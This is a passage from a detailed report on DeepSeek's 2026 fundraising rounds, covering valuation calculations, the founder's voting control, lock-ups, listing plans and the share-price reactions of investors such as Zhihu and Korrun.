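- **Employee options.** Including them would raise the valuation, but the whole pool described by 动察Beating would be worth about 25 billion yuan at the second-round price and bring the total to about 630 billion. Only part of the pool could account for 10 billion.
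- **Money still to come.** Another 10 billion yuan at the same price would bring the value to 615.5 billion, but the round would then be 115.5 billion, and nobody has reported that.
- **A higher starting price.** A pre-money valuation of 510 billion would also produce the total, but then 105.5 billion yuan would have bought only 17.14% of the company, less than the register shows.

A wrong digit is the simplest of these explanations, though there is no direct evidence for it. If a digit is wrong, the Securities Times probably got its matching figure from the same source as The Information, since two independent sources are unlikely to make the same error.

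The difference is only 1.6% of the valuation, so it hardly changes the size of anyone's investment, but it does affect how much to trust the sources. The reported size of the round, its pre-money valuation and Tencent's payment all closely match the register, but the most widely quoted number about the round does not quite match any of them.

### How much did the price rise between the rounds?

DeepSeek's price rose by about 42% between the rounds, from a post-money valuation of 350.9 billion yuan in the first to a pre-money valuation of 500 billion in the second. These are the right valuations to compare because both are for the same set of shares. 财经 put the rise at about 43%, based on a first-round valuation of roughly 350 billion.

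The post-money valuation rose 73% between the two rounds, but 105.5 billion yuan of that increase is cash from the new investors, so the price rose by less. Using the press figure of nearly 400 billion yuan for the first round would put the price rise at only 25%. The July filings are therefore important for understanding the second round too.

The state AI fund reportedly put about 980 million yuan into each round, so its holdings can be used to check how much the price rose between them. The fund holds 0.3925% of DeepSeek in total, or about 78,180 yuan of registered capital. Subtracting the 32,237 yuan from the second round leaves about 45,940 yuan from the first. The same money bought 1.425 times as many shares in June as in the autumn, so the price rose by 42.5%. This calculation doesn't require a valuation, but it relies on press reports that the two payments were equal.

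Most of the rise in valuation came quickly. The first round closed on 16 June, according to 动察Beating, and by mid-July DeepSeek was asking for a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion yuan. The valuation had reached 500 billion by early August and, as 凤凰网科技 noted in October, stayed there while the fundraising target doubled.

Investor demand therefore increased the number of shares DeepSeek sold, without any reported increase in the price. At a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, a round of 50 billion would have given new investors 9.1% of the company. The 105.5 billion they paid gave them 17.4%, which further reduced the percentages held by existing shareholders who did not buy more.

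The new shares diluted Korrun's first-round stake from 0.0114% of DeepSeek to about 0.0094%. At the second-round price, the diluted stake was worth about 57 million yuan before fees and the fund manager's share of profits, compared with the 40 million yuan Korrun had paid.

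## What is known about control, exit and investors' access to information?

Liang Wenfeng controls nearly all the votes in DeepSeek, and outside investors probably cannot sell their stakes before 2029. The evidence on control comes mainly from the business register, while the 2029 estimate is based on press reports of a planned stock-market listing and on the regulator's rules. No filing about the second round is known to describe DeepSeek's finances or the rights that investors received, so much of the other information in this section comes from first-round filings and unnamed people.

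### Liang's economic share and Liang's votes

Liang controls Hangzhou Chengce with a 99% stake. 刘 reported from the register that it is the general partner of both the first-round and second-round platforms. Liang therefore decides how both platforms vote their DeepSeek shares, although other people paid for them.

According to an estimate in 金融界, Liang directly and indirectly holds about 67.42% of DeepSeek. This is Liang's economic share, meaning Liang's portion of any profit or sale price. The article does not explain the calculation, but the register lists a direct holding of 25.60%. The other 41.8% most likely comes through Ningbo Cheng'en, the largest shareholder, in which case Liang would own about 84% of that partnership.

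| Shareholder of DeepSeek | Votes Liang commands | Liang's economic share |
|---|---|---|
| Liang, directly | 25.60% | 25.60% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70% | about 41.8% |
| Second-round platform | 17.27% | almost none |
| First-round platform | 7.04% | almost none |
| State AI fund | none | none |
| **Total** | **99.61%** | **about 67.4%** |

The votes column assumes, as press accounts do, that Liang controls Ningbo Cheng'en. Without that partnership, Liang would have 49.9% of the votes, just short of a majority. If Liang does control it, Liang does not need the votes of the investors' platforms, because Liang's direct stake and Ningbo Cheng'en's add up to 75.3%. Chinese company law requires two-thirds for the biggest decisions, such as issuing new shares or changing the company's articles.

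The second round reduced Liang's economic share from about 82% to 67%, if Liang's part of Ningbo Cheng'en stayed the same. Liang's share of the votes fell only from 99.72% to 99.61%, because the state AI fund is the only outside investor that votes its own shares. *DeepSeek的悖论* (舒书, 2026) puts Liang's share of the votes at 100%, which overlooks this fund. The fund's 0.39% of the votes is too small to block anything, unless a private agreement gives it a veto.

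郑 reports that second-round investors, like those in the first round, have no votes in DeepSeek. Tencent cannot tell the platform how to vote. As limited partners, however, the investors have some rights under China's Partnership Enterprise Law. They can take part in decisions on admitting or removing a general partner, make suggestions about management and help choose the auditor. They can obtain the partnership's audited accounts, and inspect its books where their own interests are involved. They can also sue on the partnership's behalf if the general partner neglects to enforce the partnership's rights.

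These rights apply to the platform, not to DeepSeek. The platform's accounts would show that it owns DeepSeek shares, but not necessarily what DeepSeek earned or spent. Zhihu is connected to DeepSeek even less directly, because its rights as a limited partner apply only to Monolith's fund.

Some investors asked for changes to these terms through their fund managers and learned that there was "no room to negotiate", according to a person who spoke to 杨. First-round investors had priority, and DeepSeek vetted the people behind each fund. It turned down one investor whose money several fund managers had wanted. 动察Beating describes another who tried to invest through a specially created company and failed after DeepSeek traced the source of the money.

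动察Beating also reports a rumour that Liang set a minimum of 5 billion yuan for investing directly in the second round. The register does not support a general minimum of that size because, at the rate implied by Tencent's payment, most of the platform's partners invested less, and Geely's vehicle invested about 1 billion yuan.

### How far have the listing plans got?

DeepSeek plans to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. In July, 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* relayed foreign reports that DeepSeek wanted to complete its financial reports by the end of December. It would then apply in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when the financial reports were ready, and list in 2027.

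Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare the listing. The size, timetable and target valuation were still undecided, and neither company immediately commented, according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026). The same day, a source confirmed to the 21st Century Business Herald that CITIC had begun due diligence but said the two companies had not signed a formal tutoring agreement, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026).

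Tutoring is a compulsory stage in which a broker prepares a company to be listed. It normally lasts at least three months, so DeepSeek would have needed to start by about the end of September to apply by the end of December. On 19 November 刘 still reported the year-end target. Whether tutoring has begun is unconfirmed, and if it had not begun by then, an application in early 2027 looks more likely.

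A short delay would not rule out a listing in 2027. The robot maker Unitree took 104 days to go from an accepted application to final registration on the STAR Market this year, based on the dates in 澎湃新闻's *DeepSeek、腾讯，获宇树科技战略配售* (2026). Unitree had used a procedure in which the exchange reviews an application in advance.

DeepSeek also appointed Yan Wentao as chief financial officer in late September, filling a post that had been vacant since its founding. Yan was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, and had invested in ByteDance and in two of DeepSeek's competitors, Zhipu and MiniMax. According to 动察Beating, Yan took charge of the listing and of completing the second round.

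A listing would further dilute existing investors. STAR Market rules require companies with share capital above 400 million yuan to offer at least 10% of their shares to the public, as 财经 noted in August. If DeepSeek exceeds that threshold and sells only new shares, it would raise at least 67 billion yuan at the second-round price, and each existing investor's percentage stake would shrink by at least a tenth.

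### CITIC Securities as adviser and investor

The register shows that CITIC Securities has a look-through stake of about 1.32% in DeepSeek through a subsidiary. The only evidence for its role as listing adviser is press reports.

If CITIC sponsors the listing, it will have to check DeepSeek's accounts and vouch for the prospectus, while its stake gives it a financial reason to want the listing to succeed at a high price. Sponsors on the STAR Market normally have some stake in the companies they list, because a sponsor's subsidiary has to buy shares in the offering so that the sponsor shares the risk of an inflated price. But CITIC bought its DeepSeek stake long before any offering.

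Securities industry rules have traditionally barred a broker's investment subsidiary from buying into a company once the broker has started substantive work on the company's listing. CITIC was reportedly doing due diligence by 9 September, and its subsidiary's stake entered the register in November. These dates do not show a breach, because the subsidiary may have committed its money earlier.

### When could investors sell?

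First-round investors, except the state AI fund, agreed not to sell for five years. Liang used this lock-up to discourage investors who wanted a quick exit, according to 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (2026), which summarizes The Information's reporting. 动察Beating concludes that the lock-up lasts until 2031, but 东方财富网's summary of The Information's later report includes an exception if DeepSeek lists sooner.

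The second-round lock-up is less certain. In August an investor told 财经 that it might be three years, after which the listing rules would apply. The same investor said that first-round investors were negotiating matching changes. 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) also gave three years as the expected term. No published document confirms what investors signed.

China's securities regulator also imposes a lock-up. Investors who acquire shares in the 12 months before a listing application cannot sell them for 36 months after acquiring them. 动察Beating calculates that this rule would prevent second-round investors from selling until 2029. If DeepSeek applies to list by mid-July 2027, the rule will also cover the first-round shares, which entered the register on 14 July 2026. The state AI fund would have to wait too, although its agreement reportedly has no lock-up.

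Shareholders who invested before a listing also have to wait at least a year after it to sell their shares. Tencent, for example, must hold its Unitree shares for 36 months from its first purchase or 12 months from the listing, whichever ends later.

| What happens | First-round investors can sell from | Second-round investors can sell from |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek applies by mid-July 2027, lists that year, and the contractual lock-ups end at or before the regulator's | July 2029 | November 2029 |
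| The same, but the exchange treats the platforms as Liang's holdings | 2030 | 2030 |
| DeepSeek does not list | Mid-2031 | Late 2029, if the lock-up is three years |

These dates are estimates based on the register and the rules. The second row reflects a STAR Market rule that locks a controlling founder's direct and indirect holdings for 36 months after listing. Liang controls both platforms, so the exchange could apply the rule to them, or it could treat the outside investors in them separately. 财经 reported that DeepSeek was adjusting its investment structure to meet the STAR Market's requirements, which might resolve the problem.

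Once a lock-up ends, a sale is allowed, but the platform's general partner would still control it unless the partnership agreement lets investors demand one. A company that invested through a fund would also depend on the fund's manager. Without a listing, investors would have to find a private buyer, probably one acceptable to DeepSeek.

The price in 2029 could be very different from what investors paid. Shares in Hong Kong-listed Zhipu fell 84% between their June peak and 20 October, according to 动察Beating. CXMT's shares rose 466% on their first day on the STAR Market in July.

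### Why Korrun withheld DeepSeek's accounts

Mainland companies normally include the target's main financial figures when they announce an investment. Korrun left out DeepSeek's figures under the trade-secret exemption, saying that DeepSeek was at a key stage of development, 证券时报 reported.

The explanation is plausible because DeepSeek competes by running its models cheaply, and its revenue and profit would have given competitors clues about its costs. It was also about to negotiate a second round. But under the exemption, Korrun's shareholders were told only a percentage and a price, so they couldn't judge whether the price was reasonable.

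Six weeks later, the press published much of what Korrun had withheld. According to 财经 and 动察Beating, which both relay other outlets' reporting, DeepSeek's results for January to July 2026 were:

- Revenue was about 475 million yuan, ten times the total for 2025.
- The gross margin was 44.6% overall and 82.9% on sales of model access to developers.
- The net loss was about 715 million yuan.
- Spending on AI infrastructure was about 11 billion yuan, compared with 1.2 billion in all of 2025.

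DeepSeek has not confirmed these figures, and no filing about the second round is known to include comparable ones. A listing prospectus would have to contain audited accounts.

### What first-round companies warned their shareholders about

Korrun warned in its filing that nobody had guaranteed its money back or promised a minimum return. It added that DeepSeek was at an early stage, might choose the wrong technical route and faced strong competition.

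Andon Health warned shareholders that it took no part in running DeepSeek and could not control it. It also said the investment was slow to pay back and hard to sell, and that it might not be able to exit in time, according to Yicai.

These warnings also apply to second-round investors, even if their own companies did not repeat them. These investors have no influence because they invest through the platform, and the lock-ups make their stakes hard to sell. Chinese rules also forbid managers of private funds from guaranteeing investors' capital or a minimum return, so Korrun's warning applies to every such fund.

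### How much did the investors themselves know?

One Chinese investor joined the first-round negotiations but declined to invest for lack of information. The investor told Yicai that DeepSeek's technology was among the best in the world, but that the company imposed many restrictions and disclosed too little about how it would make money and how investors could exit. This is only one anonymous account, though an investor who stayed out has less reason to praise the deal than those who invested.

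According to 机器之心, first-round investors got access to privileged financial information and priority in future rounds. 杨 found that earlier investors could get second-round allocations first. It is unconfirmed whether second-round investors received the same two rights. 杨's source said only that participants could obtain relatively little material about DeepSeek.

财经 reports that second-round investors asked more about exit than first-round investors, who had been happy just to be able to invest. According to 杨, some potential investors held back after factoring taxes and other costs into their expected returns.

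### What did Liang promise investors?

Liang reportedly made very few commercial promises to investors. Yicai obtained a transcript, more than 34,000 Chinese characters long, of a nearly four-hour meeting between Liang and investors during the first round. 证券时报's *梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出* republishes Yicai's account. DeepSeek did not respond when Yicai asked about the transcript.

In this account, Liang said that DeepSeek wanted only "a reasonable profit" and that its purpose was not to make money or go public. Prices should allow a batch of servers to pay for itself in about ten months. Liang said keeping the team together was the one interest on which DeepSeek could not compromise. Its strongest future models would probably remain open, which Liang considered compatible with charging customers.

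Other reports support the general message. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), DeepSeek's managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercialization. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang repeatedly told investors in May about the goal of artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-level abilities in all areas.

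DeepSeek has since become more commercial. 财经 reported that it raised its prices on 17 August, by 200% to 400% at peak hours for one model. Its listing plans also seem to contradict what Liang told investors, but they fit the aim of keeping the team together. Reuters' sources said Liang wanted to use money from the listing to offer researchers better share incentives, because ByteDance and Xiaomi were hiring them away.

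None of these statements is known to be a contractual promise. Investors had fair warning that DeepSeek might not maximize profit, and they had no votes with which to make it do so. Shareholders of the listed companies that invested had to rely on leaks, so it is unclear how much of this reached them.

### Terms that nobody has published

Venture capital agreements usually include rights that protect investors if things go badly. No public document is known to show whether second-round investors have any of these:

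- a liquidation preference, which repays them before other shareholders if the company is sold or closed;
- redemption rights, which let them make the company or its founder buy back their shares, often if it misses a deadline for listing;
- board seats, which give them a vote on major business decisions and a regular view of the company's affairs;
- protection against dilution, which gives them extra shares if a later round has a lower price;
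- veto rights over decisions such as selling the company;
- tag-along rights, which let them sell on the same terms when the founder sells.

In a commentary based on other press reports, 舒书 writes that outside investors in the first round received no board seats, except perhaps the state AI fund. 舒书 acknowledges that DeepSeek had not confirmed the terms. No similar report is known for the second round.

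The platform could make some of these rights hard to use. If DeepSeek or Liang owed the platform a payment, the platform's general partner would normally have to demand it, and Liang controls the general partner. The limited partners could sue on the platform's behalf, but this would be slower and more public than using a right of their own. Investors could avoid the problem by signing agreements directly with DeepSeek or Liang, and these agreements would not appear in the register.

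## How did share prices respond to the disclosures?

Zhihu's US shares rose by about 16% on the day it named DeepSeek and were up by about a third by the end of that week. In July, shares in two companies with first-round stakes had risen even faster. Andon Health's gained nearly 50% in five trading days, and Korrun's rose so sharply that the company had to publish a notice of unusual trading. No clear share-price reaction is known for the largest second-round investors or the manufacturers behind the Hengdian fund.

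Zhihu's market value rose by a small amount compared with the 1.5 billion yuan it had committed, so slightly more optimism about that investment could explain the rise. Korrun's market value rose by many times what the company had invested, which suggests that traders were excited by DeepSeek's name.

### Zhihu's shares after the announcement

Zhihu published its announcement on the evening of 23 November, after Hong Kong had closed and before New York opened. 东方财富网 carried the news at 20:16 Beijing time. Zhihu's US shares therefore moved first and closed at $2.35, up 15.76%, according to 金融界.

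The Nasdaq Golden Dragon index of US-listed Chinese companies rose 2.44% that day, according to 第一财经's *热门中概股普遍上涨，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨2.44%* (2026). Technology shares were rising anyway on news that Jensen Huang was returning as Nvidia's chief executive, as 中国宁波网's *久违了 涨停潮！多只宁波股涨停* (2026) reported. But Zhihu beat the index by about 13 percentage points. The carmaker XPeng had the next-biggest gain on 第一财经's list, at 7.43%.

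The Hong Kong market fell the next day. Many AI shares opened sharply higher and then lost their gains. The AI developer Zhipu was up 15% at one point but closed down 6.2%, 金融界 reported. Zhihu kept rising and was up about 10% at midday and just over 12%, at HK$6.11, twenty minutes before the close, according to 格隆汇. Its closing price is unconfirmed.

Zhihu's third-quarter results cannot explain either of these moves. The company released them before New York opened on 24 November, and Gelonghui (格隆汇) still described them as forthcoming near the end of Hong Kong trading.

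Several pieces of news then overlapped. Management discussed the results and promised further share buybacks. On 27 November, Zhihu reached a content agreement with DeepSeek, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek成了知乎的答案* (2026). DeepSeek's chatbot can now search Zhihu's questions, articles and discussions, and its answers cite the source and link back to Zhihu. This is the first known business cooperation between the two companies. In September, Zhihu's directors had mentioned such cooperation only as a possibility.

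| Trading session | Main news about Zhihu | Zhihu's shares | Comparison index |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 23 November | DeepSeek stake | +15.76% | Golden Dragon +2.44% |
| Hong Kong, 24 November | DeepSeek stake | about +12% shortly before the close | Hang Seng Tech −1.17% |
| New York, 24 and 25 November | Results and buybacks | about +7% over the two days | Unconfirmed |
| New York, 27 November | Content agreement | +8.76% | Golden Dragon +3.02% |

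The Hang Seng Tech figure comes from 新华网's *港股24日跌0.73% 收报22219.65点* (2026), and the 27 November figures come from 东方财富网's *热门中概股普遍上涨，纳斯达克金龙中国指数收涨3.02%* (2026). The 7% is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the changes in the other two New York sessions from the week's total gain.

By 27 November Zhihu's Hong Kong shares had gained about 28% in four trading days and its US shares 34.5%, according to 字母榜. The shares rose despite a fall in the Hang Seng Tech index early in the week, from 3,508 before the announcement (东方财富网, *11月23日港股收盘*, 2026) to 3,378 by 25 November (中金在线). Zhihu's share price in early December is unconfirmed.

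Zhihu's shares often move sharply, so DeepSeek may explain only part of the rise. On 2 November they were up 8.56% within minutes of the New York opening, while the Golden Dragon index was up just over 2% (每日经济新闻, *纳斯达克中国金龙指数涨超2%，知乎涨8.56%*, 2026). Zhihu is not known to have made any announcement about DeepSeek that day. The shares had also fallen about 40% between the buyback of 5 October, at $3.43, and the announcement. Even after the rise, they were about 20% below the buyback price.

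### How much was Zhihu's rise worth?

At three ordinary shares to each US share, the 259 million or so ordinary shares implied by Zhihu's October repurchase filing are equivalent to about 86.3 million US shares. The price before the announcement was $2.03, which follows from the $2.35 close and the 15.76% gain. Multiplying the price by the number of shares gives the market value:

$2.03 × 86.3 million = $175 million, or about 1.17 billion yuan

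The yuan figures use the exchange rate implied by the reported size of DeepSeek's round, about 6.68 yuan to the dollar.

| | 20 November | 23 November | 27 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a US share | $2.03 | $2.35 | about $2.73 |
| Market value | $175 million | $203 million | $236 million |
| Market value in yuan | 1.17 billion | 1.35 billion | 1.57 billion |
| Gain since 20 November | | 0.18 billion | 0.40 billion |
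| Gain as a share of the 1.5 billion yuan committed | | 12% | 27% |

Zhihu's commitment to the fund therefore exceeded its entire market value before the announcement. 字母榜 put the difference at 15%, but its article converted Hong Kong dollars into yuan at too high a rate, and the difference is nearer 25%. The market value it started from, HK$1.42 billion, is about 1.22 billion yuan, close to the estimate from the US share price.

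The first day's gain of 0.18 billion yuan was also small beside Zhihu's 4.24 billion yuan of cash and short-term investments. Those holdings, minus the whole commitment, still far exceeded Zhihu's market value after four days of gains. Investors may have expected the company to lose or misspend much of its money, or doubted that shareholders would receive it.

### Andon Health and Korrun in July

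On 20 July Andon Health's shares opened at the daily limit, the largest rise the exchange allows, which took their gain since 14 July to nearly 50%, according to Yicai. Korrun and By-Health rose more than 5% that morning. All three had given up some of their gains by the midday break.

Andon Health's shares may also have risen because the company had disclosed investments in other AI companies, including Moonshot AI, which develops the chatbot Kimi. The five-day period began before the companies published their filings on 16 July. DeepSeek's register entry had listed the first-round platform since 14 July, so some traders may already have traced the platform's investors.

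Korrun's shares show a similar pattern. 钛媒体 reported that they beat their benchmark index by more than 30 percentage points in total over 15, 16 and 17 July, which counts as unusual trading under Shenzhen's rules. 证券时报 covered Korrun's filing late on 16 July, so 17 July was probably the first trading day after it, and the shares rose by the 20% limit that day. Unless the index fell sharply on 17 July, about ten points or more of the excess gain must have come earlier, possibly because traders had used the register.

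Korrun tried to calm the excitement by issuing a notice in which it reported no major change in its business and repeated how small its stake was. It also warned that it might have to wait longer than planned to sell the stake and might not recover all its money, according to 证券时报.

By a rough calculation, Korrun's share price had risen far more than its stake could justify. On 17 July traders exchanged 344 million yuan of Korrun shares, 11.91% of those available to trade, 证券时报 reported. All the tradable shares were therefore worth about 2.9 billion yuan, of which that day's 20% rise had added about 480 million. Korrun had invested 40 million yuan. For its stake to gain 480 million, DeepSeek would have had to become thirteen times as valuable, at about 4.6 trillion yuan.

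Among the day's largest buyers and sellers of Korrun shares, institutions sold a net 60.1 million yuan, while investors trading through ordinary brokerage branches bought a net 38.6 million, according to the exchange. This suggests that many professionals doubted the new price, though some may simply have been taking a profit.

The size of the price move automatically triggered Korrun's notice, so the notice does not show that the exchange suspected misconduct. There is no known exchange inquiry or regulatory warning from either round about companies advertising links with DeepSeek.

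### The largest investors and the Hengdian fund

The share prices of the companies that invested the most in the second round had little reason to move when the press reported the register change on 19 November. CATL's Hong Kong shares fell on that day and the next two trading days, judging from 金融界's report that they ended a three-day losing streak on 24 November. China Telecom was among the biggest fallers in the Hang Seng index on 23 November. The stakes were so small relative to the companies that neither fall is evidence that investors disliked the deal.

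Tencent's US-traded shares rose 4.38% on 23 November and NetEase's rose 3.36%, but neither company is known to have made a new announcement about DeepSeek that day. The general rise in technology shares more easily explains both gains. Tencent fell 0.7% in Hong Kong the next day.

It is unconfirmed whether share prices moved at the twelve listed companies behind the Hengdian fund. 叶 interviewed several of the companies on 19 and 20 November but did not report their share prices. None is known to have published a notice of unusual trading. Their shares could have reacted strongly, since Korrun's did and several of the twelve have larger look-through stakes than Korrun. But none is known to have named DeepSeek in a filing, so fewer of their investors may have heard the news.

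### Why did Zhihu's shares rise?

Investors had known about Zhihu's commitment to the fund since September, so the new information on 23 November was where the money had gone. The register had already linked the fund to DeepSeek's platform, but it is unconfirmed whether Zhihu's shares moved when the press reported that link. If they did not, most investors probably either missed the connection or wanted the company to confirm it.

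Zhihu's share price could have risen simply because investors learned what the fund had bought. Suppose they had valued each yuan committed to the blind pool at only 0.88 yuan because they did not know what the manager would choose. If they then decided that a stake in DeepSeek was worth what the fund had paid, they would add 12% of 1.5 billion yuan, or 180 million yuan, to Zhihu's value. That equals the whole first-day gain, even if no one expected DeepSeek to become more valuable.

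Investors may instead have expected a profit when DeepSeek lists. 字母榜 cites forecasts from unnamed outside sources that DeepSeek could be worth 1.5 trillion to 2.5 trillion yuan after listing. It estimates that Zhihu's interest would then be worth 3.75 billion to 6.25 billion yuan. The estimate leaves out the new shares DeepSeek would issue and the fund manager's part of the profit. If the new shares reduced existing stakes by a tenth and the manager took 20% of the gain, Zhihu's profit would be about 1.5 billion to 3.3 billion yuan.

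Zhihu's shares had gained 0.40 billion yuan in value by 27 November, about a quarter of the lower estimate, and some of that probably came from the content agreement. Investors therefore did not treat the forecasts as close to certain. They had good reason to be cautious, because the listing might not happen, the price could fall, and Zhihu could not sell for years. 字母榜 reports a five-year lock-up, longer than the three years 财经's source had expected.

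Zhihu may also have risen because traders wanted shares connected with DeepSeek. Korrun is the best evidence that this happens, because its stake was worth too little to justify the rise in its shares. Zhihu's case is less clear because its investment was larger than its own market value, so the news mattered to the company whichever explanation is right. 格隆汇 wrote that investors had quickly repriced Zhihu's AI assets and stopped seeing it as only a traditional online community. That is plausible, but the article appeared while the shares were still trading and quoted no investors.

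A few price moves cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all of them predict a rise and none predicts its exact size. Investors can also act for several reasons at once. The later gains are even harder to interpret because the results and the content agreement came within days of the announcement.

Future events could provide better evidence. If DeepSeek delayed its listing and Zhihu's shares fell on a day without other important news, that would suggest investors had been counting on the listing. Comparing many companies would also help. Investors who cared about the stakes' value should push up shares most where the stake is large relative to the company, whereas traders following the DeepSeek name might push up Korrun as readily as Zhihu.
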